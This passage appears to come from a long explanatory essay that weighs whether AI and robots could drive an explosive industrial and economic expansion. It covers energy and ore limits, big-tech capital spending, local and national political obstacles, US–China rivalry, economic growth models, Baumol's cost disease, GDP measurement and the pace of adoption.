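Practical limits come sooner. The next table assumes that energy use grows at the same rate as the economy, and that solar panels turn 20% of the sunlight that reaches the ground into electricity.

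| Limit | Energy use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Panels on a tenth of all land | 550 TW | 5 |
| Waste heat warms the planet as much as doubling CO₂ would | 2,000 TW | 7 |
| Panels on all land | 5,500 TW | 8 |
| Panels on all land and sea | 19,000 TW | 10 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 200,000 TW | 13 |

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Forethought warns that the Earth would become uninhabitable if industry produced much more energy than arrives from the Sun, but waste heat would cause problems at far lower levels. At 2,000 TW, it would come to about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to cause roughly 3°C of warming. This applies mainly to nuclear and fossil energy. Solar panels add less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight.

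A robot economy that matched today's whole economy and doubled yearly could therefore keep doubling for five to ten years on Earth. One that started at a hundredth of that size could double nearly seven more times. These limits are consistent with a very large industrial explosion, but it could not continue for long unless industry moved into space or produced much more with each unit of energy.

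Energy also limits how fast the economy can double, because power stations take energy to make. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. If a solar-powered economy doubles every year, its stock of panels grows at a continuous rate of 0.69 a year, so making new panels uses about 69% of the energy the existing ones produce. That leaves about 31% for everything else, including the robots. To double every month, the economy would need panels that generate the energy used to make them in well under six weeks. Better panels and less wasteful factories could shorten this time, but the monthly and weekly doublings in some scenarios need energy technology very different from today's.

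If mining doubled every year, known ores would run out at about the same time as the easy places for solar panels. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year and has reserves of about a billion tonnes, which would last between five and six years at that rate of growth. Iron would last about as long, with production of 1.6 billion tonnes a year and reserves of nearly 90 billion. Finding ten times as much ore would add only a little over three years.

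Reserves include only ore that is worth mining at current prices, so they aren't a hard limit. The top kilometre of the continents contains enough iron for more than 20 doublings. Copper is harder to obtain, because ordinary rock contains about a hundredth as much of it as typical copper ore, and extracting it takes correspondingly more digging, crushing and energy.

Forethought doubts that materials will be a bottleneck, because shortages have never capped economic growth. People have used resources more efficiently, found substitutes or got better at mining. It also argues that carbon, oxygen and other abundant elements are enough to build a very capable machine, since the human body is made of them. The argument is good for the long run but weaker for a fast takeoff, because past economies had decades to find substitutes while they grew by a few per cent a year, and a new mine now often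 takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. Binder's estimate allows for more expensive mining and energy, which lengthen the doubling time by only about a month, but it doesn't show that mines could open quickly enough.

### Who pays for it?

Investors in *AI 2027* can already see what a superintelligence can do when they put trillions into the special economic zones. It is harder to say who pays for the years before that, when the returns are still uncertain.

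So far, most of the money has come from a few very profitable companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after this investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative for all except Microsoft.

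Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. The increase of about $270 billion over 2026 is more than four times their remaining free cash flow, so they will need much higher revenue or a lot of borrowing. If their spending then doubled every year, it would reach $4 trillion in 2029, about an eighth of everything the world now invests. No group of companies could sustain that spending on the promise of future profits alone.

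Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) lists worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. By contrast, the stock market rises 30% in 2026 in *AI 2027*.

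A fall in share prices makes raising money more expensive, especially for companies that can't pay from their own profits. It doesn't stop data centres already under construction, and all four companies still planned to spend more in 2027. If funding ran out before AIs could automate research, the takeoff would start later and with fewer chips. If it ran out afterwards, the software loop could continue on the chips companies already had.

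### Who has to allow it?

Public opposition is strong in *AI 2027* too. In July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. By October, a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, and many members of Congress want to stop it. The government offers job training and unemployment insurance, and AI development continues. The scenario therefore assumes that public anger does little to block construction, even though data centres and factories need land, water and power lines in particular places.

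American voters have started to create such obstacles. On 3 November 2026 they voted against data centres in nearly all the local ballot measures about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

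The evidence for these complaints is mixed. Ostrovsky reports that from 2020 to 2025, electricity prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average. But wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in early 2026, and new data centres contributed up to a quarter of that increase. Nitrogen dioxide levels also rose sharply near xAI's gas turbines in Memphis. According to a report described in *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026), rapid growth could lead countries such as the United States to adopt new barriers.

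Local votes alone probably won't stop a takeoff. Opponents get measures onto the ballot where they are already well organised, and a company that loses in one town can build in another. A national government could also overrule towns, as the special zones in *AI 2027* presumably require. But the votes do suggest that creating such zones would lose a government support, at least until voters saw some benefit from them.

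A single one-year delay postpones everything by a year but leaves the growth rate unchanged, while a delay that recurs with every new factory slows growth. Suppose an economy could double in 12 months if there were no delays. If equipment for every new factory had to wait six months for construction, doubling would take about 16 months. An extra year's wait for approval would raise that to about 21. Companies could avoid much of the approval delay by applying early. Refusing to open more land would limit growth more effectively, because growth would stop once the existing zones were full.

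Governments can also act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement. The Anthropic withdrawal shows that the US government can overrule a leading AI company within days. It is weaker evidence that the government could slow an intelligence explosion, because limits on release don't by themselves stop a company from using a model for its own research.

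Military rivalry is the most plausible reason for governments to remove obstacles. If leaders believed that a rival's robot factories would decide a war, they could seize land, guarantee loans and suspend environmental rules, as governments did in the Second World War. In *AI 2027*, the arms race leads governments to remove obstacles.

China would enter such a race with far more industry than the United States. It accounts for over a quarter of the world's manufacturing, compared with about a sixth for the United States, generates more than twice as much electricity and makes about 12 times as much steel. If steel output doubled every year, a 12-fold lead would put China about three and a half years ahead. China is weaker in computing power. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But an AI model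 is far easier to steal or copy than a steel industry, so the country that leads the intelligence explosion might not lead the industrial one.

Rivalry between countries can also disrupt supplies. In *AI 2027*, TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, so a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply. The IEA points out that some new data-centre technologies depend on inputs from a few producers, notably China. China could stop exporting those inputs.

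The two governments might instead agree to slow down, as they do in *AI 2040*. In *AI 2027*, China is three months behind in November 2027 and offers major concessions in exchange for a pause. Most Americans favour negotiating, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. Such an agreement would be more attractive if neither side were clearly ahead, or if both feared losing control of their AIs.

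The concentrated supply chain would make a slowdown easier to enforce. Inspectors could track new AI chips by watching one maker of lithography machines, a few dozen advanced plants and three main memory suppliers. Limiting new chips would slow the hardware loop within months, but it wouldn't stop companies from using the chips they already have to improve software.

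## Would the whole economy grow explosively?

In a self-sustaining economy, machines supply the labour and build more machines, so growth is no longer limited by the time it takes to raise and train workers. Standard growth theory implies that such an economy could grow many times faster than today's. Economists disagree mainly about how long the last tasks that require people would slow this growth.

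### Why adding machines normally stops working

A common textbook formula for output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α)

where *Y* is yearly output, *K* is capital (machines and buildings), *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent α is about one third. If a country doubles its capital but not its workforce, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26%. Doubling output this way takes eight times as much capital, and replacing what wears out then costs eight times as much too. If people invest 20% of output and 5% of the capital wears out each year, growth stops once the capital is worth four years of output, because all the investment goes into replacements.

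Output per person in rich countries has still grown by about 2% a year, because technology keeps improving. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out what changes if machines can replace workers completely. In the simplest case, once machines do all the work, the formula becomes

*Y* = *A* × *K*

Doubling capital now doubles output, no matter how much capital there already is, because the extra machines also do the work of extra workers. *A* becomes the number of machines one machine can build in a year. If owners reinvest a share *s* of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate *sA* − δ, the same formula used to find the doubling time of robot factories. This rate is constant if technology doesn't improve and keeps rising if it does.

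Full automation removes diminishing returns, but that alone doesn't make growth fast. At American manufacturers' present output per dollar of capital, reinvesting a fifth of output gives growth of only 1.6% a year. Fast growth would require owners to reinvest much more or machines to become much cheaper.

Land and other resources that nobody can manufacture would slow growth somewhat. In Trammell and Korinek's example, landowners receive 5% of income and the economy grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, compared with 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income and labour is fixed. An economy that used to grow 2% a year would grow about 27% a year, doubling roughly every three years without accelerating further. If nothing could substitute for the scarce resource, growth would eventually stop.

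Economic growth has accelerated before, with people doing what machines would do in these scenarios. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains that for most of the last 10,000 years, labour could accumulate along with capital and technology. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback ended when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI would restore it if companies could turn output into more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots.

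In *AI 2027*, growth rises by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32-fold. The world economy grows about 3% a year, so multiplying that rate by 32 would give growth of about 95% a year, and output would double in roughly a year. If the doubling time shrinks 32-fold instead, output doubles in the seven or eight months calculated earlier. Either result is far above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, at which output doubles every 2.6 years.

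### What the models find

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, machines take over one task after another, and the economy needs every task. If machines take over the same percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, the economy can keep getting closer to full automation, without reaching it, while growing at a steady, ordinary rate, because the shrinking set of human tasks still limits growth. Growth can become explosive if machines do all the work in both production and research.

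Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments on both sides and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One of their arguments combines machine labour with new ideas:

1. With existing technology, doubling the machines, including the ones that do the work, roughly doubles output.
2. Doubling research as well improves technology by about 25%, according to an estimate for the American economy that already allows for ideas getting harder to find.
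3. Together these multiply output by about 2.5. The extra output pays for still more machines and research, so growth accelerates.

The acceleration survives if doubling the machines raises output by only a little over 60%, which leaves room for some scarce resources.

Another of their arguments doesn't depend on new technology. If an AI that matches an average American worker costs $15,000 in computing and electricity, reinvesting 20% of output is enough for growth of 30% a year. The $15,000 is based on a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and it doesn't include a robot. Adding a $30,000 robot for every worker triples the cost, and by the same formula people would then have to reinvest about 43% of output to grow as fast. Most countries invest much less than that, though high returns might persuade people to invest more.

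Epoch AI built a more detailed model, described in *GATE* (2025). More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, which pays for more computing power. An imaginary planner, who knows how well AI will work, divides the world's output between consumption, chips, AI research and other capital. Expanding any kind of capital quickly costs extra. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, very large gains arrive over roughly a decade, even though tasks AI hasn't yet automated hold production back.

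The planner's investment shows how far GATE is from the real economy. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is over 30 times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend on capital in 2026. Epoch AI takes this partly as a sign that the world may be investing too little, given that workers earn about $50 trillion a year. But the planner knows in advance that AI will work, which real investors don't, and GATE assumes that an AI without a body can replace any worker, even a plumber. The model also leaves out AI's effect on technology outside computing, which biases its results in the opposite direction.

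Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together these outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a *singularity*, the point at which the equations give infinite output, within six years. So growth might explode without much automation in the rest of the economy, but the result depends on how productive software research stays, which existing data measure poorly.

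According to Trammell and Korinek, automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone may or may not be. A software explosion inside one company, like the one in *AI 2027*, could therefore produce superintelligence, but the economy might not grow much faster until machines can do physical work.

### The tasks that stay slow

Suppose every treatment at a clinic takes ten hours of work, one of which is nursing. Ten people working 40 hours a week can provide 40 treatments. Then machines take over everything except the nursing, instantly and for free. If all ten people become nurses, the clinic can provide 400 treatments a week, but adding more machines can't raise that number. Nursing's share of the cost has risen from a tenth to all of it. From then on, output grows only as fast as the nurses get quicker.

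Economists call the rising cost of such work *Baumol's cost disease*. Four players take as long to perform a string quartet as they did two centuries ago, while most goods take far less labour to make, so concerts have become relatively expensive. Charles Jones calls the slow tasks *weak links*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts his point that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

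Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of costs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so more of one task does little to make up for less of another.

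| Tasks made infinitely productive | Output if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With σ = 0.3, perfect AI for every desk job would make the economy only about a fifth larger. But this calculation assumes that everyone stays in their current job. If AI does 95% of tasks and the workers it displaces all join the 5% who do the rest, their move raises output by another factor of 20, to about 72 times its original level. That is more than six doublings, which fits Binder's point that the economy can grow a great deal even if a few tasks still need humans. Moving that many people would take years of retraining, and some of them would be bad at the new work.

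Jones and Tonetti also simulate the whole path, letting workers move and machines help with research. In one version, machines improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

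The historical rates are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks American industries had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half as high, their minimum estimate for machines' advantage in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They also assume that machines will keep taking over tasks in the pattern that fits 1950 to 2023, but an AI that could do nearly any job would take over many tasks at once. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor therefore thinks automation may come earlier than in any of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

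Weak links matter most during the transition, when AI is superb at some tasks and useless at others. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the large gains will come only when nearly all the weak links are gone, but that the risks may come sooner. Damaging one part of a hospital or a bank can be enough to shut it down, while making it work well requires improving every part.

### Leaving out the goods that need people

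A robot economy doesn't need string quartets, babysitters, lawyers or doctors, so Binder considers it irrelevant whether AI can replace them. A steel mill, a power station and a robot factory can sell to one another without any of these services. If robots can do all the work in that chain, it can keep growing while the rest of the economy grows slowly.

This is a good answer to the claim that cost disease makes an industrial explosion impossible, but only if the chain itself has no bottlenecks. If people had to approve each new mine or repair each chip-making machine, their work would limit growth just as the nurses limit the clinic.

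Such an economy would mostly produce machinery, buildings, metals and energy, so people might get little of the output at first. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can build more machines without human labour, but consumer goods still need some. If capital earns a third of the income from making consumer goods and the machines double every year, consumption doubles every three years. If machines are a poorer substitute for people in making consumer goods, growth in consumption is limited by how fast human productivity improves, however many robots there are.

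The prices of physical goods could rise at first, because investors would compete with everyone else for machinery, materials and construction workers. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Later, goods would be plentiful. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings.

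Whether people would get that share depends on who owns the machines. Workers' share of income would fall towards zero if robots could do everything, but their wages might still rise. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have different skills, existing workers as a group gain from trade with them, though wages may fall in the occupations that suit the newcomers best. Overall wages can also fall if investors buy robots instead of the tools that make human workers productive.

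Owners would have strong reasons to keep reinvesting. A country that used its output to build houses would fall behind a rival that built factories, and Binder expects this competition to keep consumption low. Governments that no longer needed taxpayers or soldiers would also have less reason to listen to their citizens, as is already true of some governments funded by oil.

### Would GDP show it?

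An industrial explosion might barely appear in gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging how fast the quantity of each good grows, giving more weight to goods on which people spend more. Suppose robot-made goods double every year and human services grow by 1%. Measured growth then depends on how people divide their spending:

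| Share of spending on robot-made goods | Measured growth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 1% | 2% |

As goods become cheaper, people may well spend a smaller share of their money on them, which would move the economy down the table. GDP also counts investment, so it would clearly show the growth if owners spent most of their income on new factories. GDP would be most misleading in an economy that produced mainly for consumers.

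New products can also make people better off while lowering measured GDP growth, as Trammell (2026) explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. In Trammell's example, an economy makes only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, which grow by 1% a year. People have as much food as before and music too, but measured growth falls. AIs that invented thousands of new products could therefore make life much better while slowing GDP growth.

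Trammell's median estimate is that GDP growth will peak at about ten times today's rate, but he considers rates millions of times higher possible if machines do everything. He gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, will permanently limit GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Such a limit could hold down GDP even during an industrial explosion, so electricity use or tons of steel would be better evidence of one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) avoids the problem by defining an industrial explosion in physical terms.

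### Does adoption set the pace?

Companies have usually been slow to benefit from new technology. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the building around many small motors. In a forecast collected in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Goldman Sachs assumes that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted the technology. It predicts that generative AI will raise American productivity by 15% over roughly ten years, without any robots. Economist Daron Acemoglu estimates a far smaller gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). Binder objects that estimates this low effectively assume AI will never improve on its 2023 abilities.

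In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that adoption will be slow, though they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly. They think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their view, even AI that automates AI research need not lead to superintelligence.

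A hospital illustrates why this could take a long time. An AI might diagnose patients better than doctors do, but the hospital still has to connect the AI to patient records, decide who is responsible for mistakes, retrain staff and satisfy regulators and insurers. Some of these steps require committee decisions, which a better model does little to speed up.

The counter-argument is that a new company could use AI for every job from its first day and undercut competitors that were still reorganising. Binder compares the arrival of human-level AI to the arrival of skilled workers, whom employers can use without redesigning anything. Places that banned AI-run companies would lose business to places that allowed them. On this view, slow adoption would delay explosive growth by a few years at most.

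How well this works depends on the customer. An AI-run company that makes steel or electricity can sell a standard product to buyers who don't care who made it. One running a school or a hospital needs a government licence and the trust of parents or patients, and many of its customers are themselves slow organisations. Slow adoption is therefore a much stronger argument against rapid growth across the whole economy than against rapid growth in a robot economy that sells mainly to itself. Even a robot economy needs land, permits and grid connections at the start, and a delay of a few years would rule out *AI 2027*'s timetable.

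### What the growth data show

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether explosive growth is near. If machines were about to take over the economy, capital's share of income should be rising and productivity growth should be speeding up, among other signs. Most of the tests came out negative, and the trends that did point towards explosive growth were too slow to produce it for many decades.

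Jones and Tonetti provide newer figures for one of the tests. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that rate, it would reach 100% in about another 150 years. But growth could explode even if the share stayed steady. In their central simulation, the share hardly changes while growth accelerates, because machines take over more tasks and those tasks become cheaper at about the same rate.

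Long-run growth hasn't accelerated either. Davidson found that income per person in the leading economies had grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Most of these data come from before AI could do much work, so they are weak evidence of how AI will affect growth once it can.

Recent growth figures are hard to interpret because building AI raises output before using it does. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft's combined capital spending was about $96 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is an annual rate of nearly $400 billion, or more than 1% of American GDP. Part of the money went to imported chips and foreign data centres, which add nothing to American output. The rest raises GDP even if the data centres turn out to be useless. Companies that reorganise around AI, by contrast, lower measured productivity at first, because they pay for the work now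 and benefit later.

Explosive growth would also be nearly invisible at first. Suppose a fully automated sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. In the first year, the automated sector adds about 0.1 percentage points to growth, less than the usual revisions to the statistics. After five years it adds almost 3 points, and after a little over ten it is as large as the rest of the economy.

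Both sides would therefore expect to see ordinary growth today. When Jones and Tonetti use the historical rate of automation, even a future that ends in infinite income looks the same for the next 75 years as one in which people always do some essential tasks.
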